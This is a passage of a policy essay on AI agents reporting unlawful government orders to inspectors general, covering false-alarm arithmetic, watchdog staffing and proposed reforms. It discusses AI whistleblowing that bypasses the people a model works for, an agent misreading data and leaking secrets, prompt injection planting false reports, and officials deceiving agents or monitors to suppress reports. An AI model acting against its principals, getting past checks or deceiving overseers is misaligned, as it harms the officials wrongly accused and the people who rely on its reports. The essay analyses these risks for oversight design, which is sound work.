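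OpenAI took a similar position in its *Model Spec* (2025), the public rules for its models, which listed whistleblowing among the goals that a model must not adopt for itself. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on October 29, 2026, organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found no fundamental change to the "chain of command," which ranks OpenAI's rules above application developers' instructions, and those above users' instructions. The new edition tells the model to flag compromised oversight and decisions it disagrees with, but not to replace a human's judgment with its own. Telling an official that an order looks unlawful is a much smaller step than reporting it to an inspector general, which would probably still require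 permission.

The Defense Department could give that permission. If the department or its contractor built the agent in the running example, the builder's instruction to report unlawful orders would outrank anything the official typed. The official could not cancel that instruction by telling the agent to keep the list of twenty critics secret.

However, a department that doesn't want such reports can choose not to create a channel for them, and an agent following these rules would then decline the order and tell nobody else. That is a weakness if the main fear is that a department's leaders are breaking the law. But an agent that can bypass its department could also misunderstand a spreadsheet and send secrets to a reporter. While nobody knows how often models make such mistakes, the developers' caution seems right.

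### Would the agent be right about the law?

The drug company test required little legal skill, since almost anyone would recognize a plan to hide patients' deaths as wrong. Government orders are often harder to judge, and there is little public evidence on how well models can tell lawful orders from unlawful ones.

In the running example, a good model can probably state what the Privacy Act allows, but it can't determine whether one of the twenty people is under a genuine investigation. Anthropic warned in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model's whistleblowing could misfire if users gave it "incomplete or misleading information" and encouraged it to take initiative. Incomplete information is normal on a classified network, because security rules deliberately limit what each user and system can see.

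The agent could ask the official for the legal authority behind the search before it reports anything. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new rules tell the model to seek clarification when it needs to. Asking would clear up many innocent cases. An official with something to hide might lie, but the lie would be logged with the order, and an investigator could check it.

People disagree about whether some orders are lawful, such as those for the strikes on suspected drug boats. An agent that agreed with the critics of the strikes might report every strike it helped to plan, and the inspector general would receive the same legal argument dozens of times. Supporters of presidential control would count all of those reports as false, because the executive branch's lawyers had already concluded that the strikes were lawful, while critics would count them all as true. Any claim about how accurate AI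 reports are therefore depends on who decides which orders were unlawful.

### Why most reports could be false

Suppose the Defense Department's AI agents receive a million instructions a day, which is plausible given how widely its personnel already use AI. If ten of those instructions are unlawful and the agents report 90% of them, they send nine true reports. If they also wrongly report 0.1% of the lawful instructions, they send about 1,000 false reports. Fewer than one report in a hundred would then be true.

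The table repeats the calculation with other error rates. All the numbers are invented. The last column assumes that a person spends half an hour on each report and works eight hours a day.

| Lawful instructions wrongly reported | True reports a day | False reports a day | Share of reports that are true | Staff needed to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.1% | About 625 |
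| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% | About 63 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | About 10 | 47% | Just over 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | About 1 | 90% | Less than 1 |

To test whether Claude could sabotage its work unnoticed, Anthropic set an AI monitor to flag about 1% of harmless transcripts as suspicious. A monitor could be set to flag far fewer, but that 1% rate on the Defense Department's logs would produce the 10,000 false reports in the top row.

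The inspector general's workload depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would add about one true report a day, while cutting false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would remove 990 false ones. An agent that caught six of the ten unlawful orders and sent ten false reports would be much more useful than one that caught nine and sent 1,000. But a cautious agent would mostly miss the ambiguous orders, and officials who knew this could learn to write ambiguous ones.

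The share of reports that are false also depends on how rare unlawful orders are. If only one instruction in a million is unlawful, an agent that wrongly reports 1 in 100,000 lawful instructions will still send about eleven false reports for every true one.

The department could measure the false-alarm rate fairly easily before it opened a channel. If the agents handled 300,000 ordinary, lawful instructions without reporting any, the department could be about 95% confident that the rate for such instructions was below 1 in 100,000. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials.) The catch rate would be harder to measure. The department presumably has few confirmed unlawful orders to test with, so testers would have to invent some, and a model might treat an invented order differently from a real one.

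False alarms would also come in clusters, because every copy of a model has the same misunderstandings. A secret but properly authorized program that the agents don't know about might prompt 400 reports in a morning, though one phone call could settle them all. It is more worrying if the model fails to recognize a certain kind of unlawful order, because then every copy would miss it every time.

Vendors might have reasons to accept a high false-alarm rate. A company that expects to be blamed if its agent misses an unlawful order, but not if the agent wastes an investigator's time, will want the agent to report anything doubtful. Banks have a similar incentive to over-report suspicious transactions, and people who work on financial crime have long complained about this "defensive" filing.

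### How many complaints do watchdogs receive now?

The small office that oversees the Government Accountability Office processed 51 substantive hotline complaints in half a year and opened nine investigations (GAO OIG, 2026). The higher of the two main false-alarm rates would produce almost twenty times as many AI reports in a single day as the office processed complaints in that half-year.

CIGIE's Integrity Committee, which handles allegations against inspectors general and their senior staff, gives a larger comparison. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) counts 16,245 complaints from October 2020 through March 2025, or about ten a day. If the Defense Department's agents sent 1,000 false reports a day, they would pass that total in a little over two weeks. If they sent ten false reports and nine true ones a day, they would send about twice as many as the committee received.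 Neither body is a close match for the Defense Department's hotline, which serves a much larger organization and could probably handle nineteen more complaints a day.

The committee's 16,245 complaints from people resulted in only 460 cases for review, less than 3%, and the committee completed 15 investigation reports in the period. The other complaints were not necessarily false, and many probably fell outside the committee's narrow job. Still, a channel in which nearly half the reports were true would compare very well with an ordinary complaint desk. Inspectors general are used to weak complaints, so the unusual danger with AI is the number of reports.

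### Fewer people to read them

The offices have fewer people to do this work than they had in late 2024. *Oversight diminished* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that by May 31, 2026, the average inspector general's office in a cabinet department had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The administration had not expected staffing to fall that low until the end of fiscal year 2027. Government Executive (2026) cites a smaller drop of about 12% from Public Citizen, but that figure dates from March and covers all inspector general employees, whereas the Partnership's is an average across the cabinet offices.

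Inspectors general have also been issuing fewer reports. In the six months to March 2026, the offices at cabinet departments issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than their 2020 to 2024 average. The Education Department's office issued 66% fewer audit reports.

Part of this drop may be temporary, because a 43-day government shutdown took up nearly a quarter of those six months. But staff cuts probably explain much of it. The Treasury, Education and Housing offices lost the largest shares of their staff (25% to 31%) and had the steepest falls in investigative reports (more than 50% each). The Partnership points out that most investigations are discretionary, so a shrinking office tends to cut them first. Investigating an AI report would be new discretionary work.

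Congress might also be slow to learn that an office could not keep up. Inspectors general describe their workload in twice-yearly reports, and the Homeland Security inspector general's report for the half-year ending in September 2025 took nine months to reach the public. The Partnership calculates that this was about five months past the legal deadline. The office blamed shutdowns for delaying the report's preparation.

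Staff numbers may overstate what the offices would do. A senior official told NOTUS that career officials running offices temporarily were "scared to death to do anything". At the Education Department's office, an employee said agents had become afraid of attracting attention after a senior investigations official was moved to a technology job and lost her law enforcement status. At Labor, Inspector General Anthony D'Esposito fired the career official who ran investigations almost as soon as he arrived, according to two people familiar with the decision. Most of these accounts come from anonymous employees, and the White House says the President is restoring integrity to government. But if the accounts are accurate, some offices would not want to investigate a senior official's order, and a thousand false reports a day would give them an acceptable excuse for not doing so.

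### What the offices know about AI

Reviews by two inspectors general give some idea of their offices' technical skill. In July 2025, the Interior Department OIG's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development and Operations* described the department's AI, mostly as of October 2024. It defined terms such as "neural network", summarized federal policies, and reported that the department's list of AI uses had grown from 38 to 180. The office could not determine how much the department spent on AI because the department had mixed AI spending with its other technology costs.

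The Veterans Affairs inspector general issued a more pointed warning about chatbots in January 2026. *VA watchdog issues warning on AI use by medical staff* (Nieberg, 2026) describes the two-page memo, which covered two chat tools that doctors used to help write patient records. The department had introduced them without consulting its own patient safety center and had no formal process for finding and fixing the risks. The memo did not describe any specific case that had put a patient at risk, but it cited outside research in which AI tools made mistakes or left out information in 1% to 3% of cases involving patient data. Writing medical summaries is different from judging orders, but an agent that misread government files that often could easily produce more false alarms than the 1 in 1,000 used in the calculation.

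Both offices checked whether a department had counted, reviewed and recorded what it should have, as auditors are trained to do. Auditors could use the same skill to find out whether the Defense Department ever checks that its agents' reporting function still works, or whether anyone tracks how many reports turn out to be false. Neither review suggests that the office behind it could explain why an agent reported one official and not another who sent a similar order. The Defense Department's office may have more technical staff than these two.

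An inspector general could often investigate a report without understanding the model. In the running example, investigators could read the order, ask the official for its purpose and check the answer. They would need technical skill if the official claimed that somebody had altered the log or tricked the agent, and a well-advised official might make that claim in every case.

### Could AI do the sorting?

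A second AI model could screen the reports before a person reads them. If it passed on 90% of the true reports and only 2% of the false ones, the 1,009 daily reports would shrink to about 28, eight of them true. Two people could read that many.

This assumes that the two models make different mistakes. If the sorter is another copy of the agent's model, it will tend to accept the agent's mistaken reasoning and pass on most of the false reports. A model from another developer should do better. Giving the sorter more information would probably help even more. With access to a register of authorized investigations, it could immediately find that one of the twenty critics was the subject of a real inquiry, but somebody would still have to explain the other nineteen. The register would be one of the department's most sensitive secrets, though, and officials would have good reasons not to give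 another AI system access to it.

The sorter would also discard about one true report a day, along with some 980 false ones. If staff read a random sample of fifty discards a day, they would find a true report about once every three weeks. If the sorter broke down and began to discard every true report, they would find one about every two days, so the office would notice fairly soon. But reading fifty reports a day would take about three people, more than the reports the sorter passes on would need.

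Sorting reports by machine may well be quicker and more consistent than having tired staff do it, and Hegseth has already asked the military departments to explore it. But if the department controlled the settings, it could reduce the number of reports about its own leaders without openly refusing any.

### Planted reports

Someone could also deceive an agent into sending a false report. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a document that the model treats as an instruction. A foreign intelligence service might use it to make an agent accuse a capable officer of ordering something illegal. A colleague with a grudge could also trigger a false report by typing an unlawful order on someone else's unlocked computer. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new rules list manipulation by third parties as a main source of risk.

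People also file false complaints with hotlines, but someone who lies to an investigator risks prosecution. Someone who deceives an AI agent never speaks to the investigator and may be hard to identify. The inspector general's best protection is to treat an AI report as a lead and take no action against the accused official until people have checked the log, including the documents the agent read just before it sent the report. This protects innocent officials fairly well, but it makes each report take longer to handle.

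An official could also prevent a report by deceiving the agent. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's rules tell the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, "unless explicitly instructed otherwise". The official in the running example might tell the agent that the twenty critics were part of a training exercise. In genuine exercises, by contrast, agents would report invented orders, and the hotline would have to work out that nobody had meant them.

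More simply, an official who wanted to close the channel could have aides send the agents several hundred lawful orders that looked suspicious, wait for the reports, and show Congress the percentage that were false. The department would then have a reasonable argument for ending the experiment, particularly if some of the reports had held up promotions. Hegseth's complaint that weak allegations stall careers would be much stronger if an AI were accusing a thousand officials a day.

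False reports could ruin the channel even if no one meant them to. Staff who have read hundreds of mistaken reports will start to skim all of them, including the few that are true. Complaints from people would wait in the same queue unless the office kept them separate. An inspector general who had publicly pursued a senior officer over a planted report would probably be slower to act on the next one.

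## Which reforms would make inspectors general more dependable recipients?

The most reliable way to protect an AI report would be to send a copy, when it is filed, to someone the President cannot remove. Most published reforms try to protect the inspector general instead. Several are good ideas, but few would have made much difference on the night of January 24, 2025, when the President fired more than a dozen inspectors general.

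To test each reform, suppose the agent in the running example had reported the list of twenty critics on January 21, 2025, the new administration's first full day. Three days later, President Trump fired Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general. Hotline staff would probably not have read the report by then. The report would have stayed in the office's files and a career deputy would have taken over, so it might well have survived without any reform. But what happened to it next would have depended on staff who had just seen their boss fired. A reform passes the test if, by Monday, January 27, someone outside the President's control would have had the report and could have acted on it.

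| Reform | Origin | Would it have passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Move inspectors general to Congress | Published proposal | Yes, but they might have struggled to get the log |
| Fixed terms and removal only for cause | Published proposal | Only if the courts upheld the limits |
| Funding cuts after an improper firing | A former inspector general | Only if the threat had deterred the firing |
| Stricter rules on acting heads | Inference | No, since a career deputy took over anyway |
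| Protected budgets | Published proposal | No |
| Narrower prohibition powers | Inference | No |
| Immediate copy to a second recipient | Inference, building on Forethought | Yes, if the recipient was outside the executive branch |
| Copy the agency cannot delete | Inference | Only if someone outside the executive branch held it |
| A different inspector general for reports about an agency head | Inference | Only by luck |
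| Specialist unit for AI reports | Inference | No |

### Moving inspectors general to Congress

Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* uses the Government Accountability Office (GAO) as its model. The Treasury Department audited the executive branch's spending until 1921, when Congress gave the job to GAO, a new office under a Comptroller General who serves a single 15-year term. The President appoints the Comptroller General after congressional leaders recommend candidates, but only Congress can start a removal, which requires a listed cause and a hearing. President Woodrow Wilson vetoed the first version of the law because he thought he should be able to fire the Comptroller General. Herbert Hoover tried to dismantle the office in 1932 but failed.

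With that sort of tenure, Storch could not have lost his job by email. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General may not exercise executive powers, because Congress can remove him. Inspectors general who moved to Congress would therefore probably lose the power to make arrests and carry out search warrants. That would matter little in the running example, which is mostly fact-finding, but it would hurt the fraud cases that take up much of the offices' time.

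It is also unclear who could appoint them. The Constitution lets the President, the courts and department heads, but not Congress, appoint officers of the United States. Just Security cites the Congressional Research Service's view that no court has decided whether inspectors general have enough authority to count as officers. Congress would have a better claim to choose them if they only investigated and reported. It could also avoid the dispute by leaving the appointment to the President, as it did with the Comptroller General.

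For AI reports, the most serious drawback would be reduced access to records. An inspector general inside a department can open files on its cloud systems directly, while an official who works for Congress has to ask for them. GAO, which works for Congress, sued for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2002. The law also bars GAO from suing for records about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and a President might well designate the search for the twenty names that way.

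Congress could give the relocated offices stronger access rights and enforce them through its control of funding. According to Just Security, Congress once used the funding of the Commerce Department's general counsel to make the department give records to its inspector general.

People who believe in presidential control might find this reform easier to accept than for-cause protection. The President could dismiss everyone in the executive branch, and the majority in *Slaughter* accepted that Congress may create bodies to help with its own work. But agency heads would lose their internal investigators and probably hire new ones, who would have no duty to tell Congress anything.

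### Making removal harder or more expensive

Eichenthal and colleagues suggest fixed terms and removal only for cause. A House bill introduced in June 2025, the *Integrity in Government Act of 2025*, would also limit the reasons for removing certain inspectors general. *Slaughter* makes such limits constitutionally doubtful for officials who run criminal investigations. A fixed term without a for-cause rule is probably constitutional but does little, because a President can still fire the inspector general before it ends. In 2025, Trump removed Hampton Dellinger as head of the Office of Special Counsel, the whistleblower agency, partway through his five-year term.

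The same bill would create an inspector general for the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). An AI agent working there currently has no inspector general of its own to report to. The President could fire this inspector general too, so the office would be more useful for reports about aides acting without the President's approval than for reports about the President.

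Government Executive's *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* describes a public event in September 2026 where several former leaders of CIGIE discussed other ideas. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump fired from the Interior Department, wondered whether Congress could automatically cut an agency's funding when a President improperly fires its inspector general. This might survive *Slaughter* because the President would keep the power to remove inspectors general. Greenblatt acknowledged that a President who wanted to shrink the agency would welcome the cut. For example, the administration was already dismantling the US Agency for International Development when it fired that agency's inspector general.

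A cut to the White House's own budget would avoid that problem, though this is an inference and Greenblatt did not propose it. Courts might see such a cut as an attempt to control removals by other means. Any such penalty would also come after the inspector general has left, so it would protect a pending report only if the President took the threat seriously beforehand. Greenblatt himself said, "I don't know what the answer is."

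He also mentioned an argument by Fernando Laguarda, the law professor who criticized joint enforcement work. Laguarda argues that the Supreme Court's treatment of Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook might leave room to protect inspectors general. Courts would have to stretch the central bank's exception a long way to cover them.

Greenblatt also wants Congress to require by law that CIGIE review possible nominees, as it used to do. Tammy Hull, the Postal Service's inspector general and CIGIE's acting chair until April 2026, said the review panel no longer gives its views on the President's choices, though it still does so for inspectors general whom agencies appoint. A President could ignore a bad review, but senators would have it before they voted. The requirement would not have helped on January 24, but it might have affected who was running the Defense Department's office a year later,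 when a slow investigation of the twenty files would still have been open.

### Acting heads

The 2022 limits on acting inspectors general worked at the Defense Department, but they have a gap. The Congressional Research Service reports that some inspector general offices now have political appointees in management jobs below the inspector general, which it calls "a marked deviation from past precedent". Because the limits require only 90 days in a senior job at an inspector general office, a political appointee who arrived in March could be acting inspector general by July. Congress could close the gap by limiting acting posts to career employees, although nobody appears to have proposed this for the sake of AI reports.

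How much this would achieve is debatable. Some observers told Congress that acting heads who want the permanent job have a reason to avoid trouble. In a GAO survey, some inspectors general and their staff said that acting heads have the same legal powers as permanent ones and are usually career employees who value independence. The critical Signal report that Steven Stebbins finished as acting head supports the second view.

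An easier improvement would be to deliver every AI report to the deputy and the office's chief lawyer as well as to the inspector general. If three people had already had the report, it would not have needed a handover. This would fail the strict form of the test because all three would still work for the executive branch, but the office would be much less likely to forget the case.

### Money and the prohibition power

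Allison Lerner, a former CIGIE chair, recommended at the September event that Congress fund the council directly instead of through contributions from its members. She worried that some inspectors general might now refuse to pay.

Direct funding would not have prevented the shutdown of October 2025, however. The council already had more than $27 million in its account, according to the *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026) from the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and several allies, but OMB refused to release it. OMB normally controls the release of directly appropriated money in the same way. The shutdown lasted 48 days, after which OMB began to release money in quarterly installments. By the end of January 2026 the council had committed $3.2 million, compared with more than $8.8 million a year earlier.

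To fix this, Congress would have to remove OMB from the process. The law already lets the US International Trade Commission, a small agency that handles trade disputes, control the release of its own funds, and Congress could presumably extend that arrangement to CIGIE and the inspectors general. This would help an office pursue a case for two years against the administration's wishes, though it would not have mattered in January 2025, when the Defense Department's office still had its money.

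The prohibition power also played no part in the January removals. Congress could still narrow that power for the cases where an AI report would be most sensitive. It could, for example, bar agency heads from stopping investigations into their own conduct, require same-day notice to Congress of any prohibition, and let investigators keep preserving evidence while a prohibition is in effect.

Congress could also make it harder for agencies to obstruct an investigation without formally prohibiting it. If an agency had not supplied requested records within 30 days, its head would have to hand them over or invoke the prohibition power in writing and give Congress the reasons. The Secretary of Homeland Security, for instance, would keep the final say over real secrets but would have to use it openly. Smaller agencies, whose heads lack the prohibition power, would have to supply the records.

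### Who oversees the inspectors general?

If an inspector general suppressed an AI report, a person who knew about it could complain to CIGIE's Integrity Committee. The committee consists mostly of inspectors general, with one member each from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. When it decides to investigate, it asks another agency's inspector general to do the work.

GAO's 2026 review found that this system works poorly. Investigations are legally supposed to take no more than 150 days, but five completed investigations that GAO examined took between 427 and 1,246 days. The investigating offices failed to send the committee 37 of the 90 required monthly updates. In four of the five cases, the committee's final report differed from the investigators' conclusions, and it did not always explain why. GAO chose the five cases itself, so they may not be typical. GAO also found that a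 single program manager had been deciding which complaints were frivolous, although the committee's standards required a lawyer to check. CIGIE accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

One busy person could easily call an AI report frivolous, along with other complaints. If the committee did take the case, three years would be a long time to wait for it to rule that an inspector general should have read a message.

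### The bill to abolish CIGIE

House Republicans have proposed a more drastic response to the same problems. In a July 2026 letter to CIGIE, the House Oversight Committee (2026) said it had raised concerns about the Integrity Committee's "opacity and failures" for almost five years. On July 16, Representative Clay Higgins introduced the *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2026* (H.R. 9725), which would abolish CIGIE.

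The House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026), offered by House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer, would close CIGIE one year after the bill became law. The director of OMB would write the standards for inspections, mediate most disputes between offices over jurisdiction, and run the website that publishes their reports. The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* adds that the government's law enforcement training centers would take over the training of investigators and auditors. The bill doesn't reassign the Integrity Committee's job of investigating inspectors general, even though it grew out of complaints about how badly the Integrity Committee did that job.

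*Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the bill's supporters cited GAO's findings. They have a reasonable case that the present system needs to change. Lerner herself says it "looks like IGs pitted against IGs" and would move the Integrity Committee to the Office of Special Counsel. Greenblatt agreed that the committee should leave CIGIE but warned that a partisan could end up running the Office of Special Counsel. A believer in presidential control could add that OMB answers to an elected President, whereas CIGIE is a group of inspectors general supervising one another.

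The critics object mainly to the new supervisor. In its letter, CREW quotes a federal appeals court's description of OMB's director as the cabinet officer "functionally, if not actually, closest to the President", and argues that OMB should not write rules for investigators when it had just spent months withholding CIGIE's money. Fifteen former inspectors general and acting inspectors general opposed the bill in a letter published by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). They included Steve Linick, Christi Grimm and Paul Martin, all of whom Trump had fired. John Roth, a former Homeland Security inspector general, argues in POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026) that CIGIE gives inspectors general a common voice when an agency restricts their access to information. He cites a 2015 Justice Department legal opinion as an example. Congress strengthened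 inspectors general's access rights the following year.

The critics have the stronger argument. GAO's findings are a good reason to repair or replace the Integrity Committee, but not a reason to have the President's budget office write the inspection standards. Still, keeping CIGIE would not guarantee independence. Its chair in July 2026 was Cheryl Mason, the Veterans Affairs inspector general who had ended her office's early public alerts.

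Under the bill, OMB could influence the handling of AI reports indirectly, for example by deciding what an inspection of an agency's AI systems should look for or by mediating when two offices both claimed a report. The bill would not let OMB read or close a report. Many intelligence matters would be exempt from mediation, so OMB might not mediate a dispute between the Defense Department's and the National Security Agency's inspectors general over the twenty files.

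The House Oversight Committee approved the bill in July. It had gone no further by late September, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). It will lapse unless both chambers pass it and the President signs it by early January 2027.

### Sending each report to two recipients

Changes to the reporting channel could help even if Congress never strengthened the inspectors general. Forethought has suggested congressional committees and the FISA court as recipients of AI flags. A small extension would be to send each report to the inspector general and one of these bodies at the same time. This design and those that follow are inferences.

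Under the simplest design, the system that sends the agent's log to the inspector general also sends it to the intelligence committees over a classified link. This easily passes the test, because on January 27 the committees' staff would have had the order, the time and the official's account name, and the White House could not have changed that by sending an email.

It would also have serious drawbacks. If the agents often raised false alarms, the committees would receive hundreds of unchecked, mistaken accusations a day, and a staff member might leak one about an innocent officer. The President could also object on constitutional grounds. Justice Department lawyers have long argued that Congress cannot let employees give it classified information without the President's approval, and they would surely say the same about software.

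A sealed copy would reduce both problems. The system would store an encrypted copy of each report with GAO, which could see that the report existed but could not read it. The committees would hold the key, but could use it only if the inspector general asked them to or if nobody in the inspector general's office had opened the report within 30 days.

If the agent had filed its report on January 21, 2025, and nobody had read it, the committees could have opened the copy on February 20. That is later than the test requires, but still more than a year before a typical investigation would end. An acting inspector general could still suppress the report by opening it and doing nothing, so Congress might also set a deadline for a written decision.

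The committees could also gain access whenever a President removed an inspector general, a rule that would have taken effect immediately in January 2025. But a President who dismissed an incompetent inspector general, with full notice and good reasons, would then also expose thousands of sensitive records to political opponents. Courts might treat that as a penalty for using the removal power. The 30-day rule is safer because it applies whether or not anyone has been fired.

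### A copy the agency cannot delete

The second recipient needs a log that nobody has edited. Financial regulators had a similar problem with brokers' records, and for years they required firms to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The Defense Department could buy such storage for the agent's logs. But if its own staff ran the storage, they could still restrict who saw the records or stop new entries from being added.

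A less intrusive method uses digital fingerprints. Every hour, a program would turn the new part of the log into a short string of characters and send only that string to GAO. Nobody could reconstruct the log from the string, so it would reveal almost nothing secret. But if an official later changed even one word of the order, the log would produce a different string, and an investigator could prove that somebody had tampered with it. Fingerprints cannot restore a deleted log, so an investigator in 2025 could have proved that a record was missing but could not have read it.

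The inspector general also needs a way to detect when the channel fails. The office could have someone send the agent an invented unlawful order every day, at an unpredictable time. A missing report would mean that either the connection had broken or the agent had stopped reporting. If the department's technical staff tried to block reports of real orders, they could not easily let the test reports through unless they could recognize the test orders.

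### Reports about an agency head

When a report concerns the Secretary or the Secretary's close staff, the system could send it to a different department's inspector general. CREW's letter gives some reason to do this at the Defense Department. It quotes an April 2026 reply in which the department's inspector general, Platte Moring, said he would not investigate a matter that the Secretary "indicated that he had decided not ...". Moring may have had good reasons in that case, but his reply would worry anyone reporting an order that came from the Secretary.

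The Integrity Committee already assigns cases to outside offices and pays their costs, so having an inspector general from another department investigate is workable. But GAO found in its review that committee officials had trouble finding offices willing to take the work and treat it as a priority, so it would be better to assign partners in advance. The assignments should form a chain, so that no two inspectors general investigate each other's departments and are tempted to trade favors. Congress would also have to extend each partner's right of access, which normally covers only its own agency's records, and each partner would need investigators with the necessary clearances.

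This would protect well against a Secretary but poorly against a President. The Justice Department's inspector general kept his job in the firings of January 24, 2025, so a report sent to him would have stayed with him. A report sent to the State Department's inspector general would have been in another office whose head had just been fired.

### A specialist unit

Most inspectors general could not afford their own engineers who understand AI agents, but they could share them. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general that Congress set up in 2020 to oversee relief spending, built data-analysis tools that other offices could use. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has extended the committee to 2034, partly because its skills could be useful elsewhere.

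A similar unit for AI reports could resolve related false alarms together and keep old versions of each AI agent for comparison. It could also publish the share of reports that turned out to be true, which would make it harder for the agency to discredit the channel by citing selected failures.

The unit should probably advise the offices and leave the cases with them. If it handled every AI report in the government, a single dismissal or budget decision could stop all of them. The pandemic group illustrates this risk. The chair of CIGIE now chooses the group's chair, but H.R. 9725 would give that choice to the President.

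### What Australia's inspectors-general can do

Australia gives its watchdogs firmer tenure and stronger powers than American inspectors general have. Its Parliament created the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security in 1986 as an office outside the agencies it oversees. The Prime Minister must consult the leader of the opposition about the appointment. The term lasts up to five years, and the government can end it early only on limited grounds such as misbehavior or incapacity. The Inspector-General can enter an agency's premises and compel people to answer questions under oath, even if the answers incriminate them, though prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against them.

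The office cannot make binding recommendations, and it may examine a minister's actions only as far as necessary to examine an agency. In the running example, it could therefore investigate the officers who compiled the twenty files more easily than a minister who had asked for them.

Its review of the Mamdouh Habib case is comparable to the American review of Maher Arar's. Habib, an Australian citizen, was arrested in Pakistan in 2001 and held in Egypt and at Guantánamo Bay until 2005. The Prime Minister asked the Inspector-General to examine the Australian agencies' role in December 2010, and the review took about a year, compared with five years for the Arar report. The office's compulsory powers may have helped, but the Prime Minister's request did too. Like Arar, Habib had been free for years when the review came out.

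The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, who investigates the military from outside its chain of command, is a better comparison for orders in combat. In 2016 the head of the army asked the office to look into rumors that special forces had murdered prisoners and civilians in Afghanistan. The rumors had surfaced in research by Samantha Crompvoets, a sociologist studying the forces' culture. Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, led the inquiry, which interviewed 423 witnesses.

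His report, published in redacted form in November 2020, found credible information that 25 Australian soldiers had taken part in the unlawful killing of 39 people. The government set up a special office to investigate the crimes, and police charged a former soldier with murder in March 2023. The inquiry probably needed the power to compel answers, because soldiers had kept quiet for years. But criminal investigators could not rely on what soldiers had been forced to admit, so they had to find other evidence.

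The inquiry lasted more than four years and continued through a change of prime minister. But most of the killings took place in 2012 and 2013, and the office began its inquiry only after somebody else had collected the rumors. Secure tenure and strong powers let investigators finish a very difficult case, but did not get them the information any sooner. An AI agent might do so if it reported unlawful orders on the day it received them.

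Congress could copy the Australian powers more easily than the Australian tenure protections. A law that allowed inspectors general to compel testimony, as the bill that failed in 2018 would have, would raise few of the problems that *Slaughter* creates for limits on removal.
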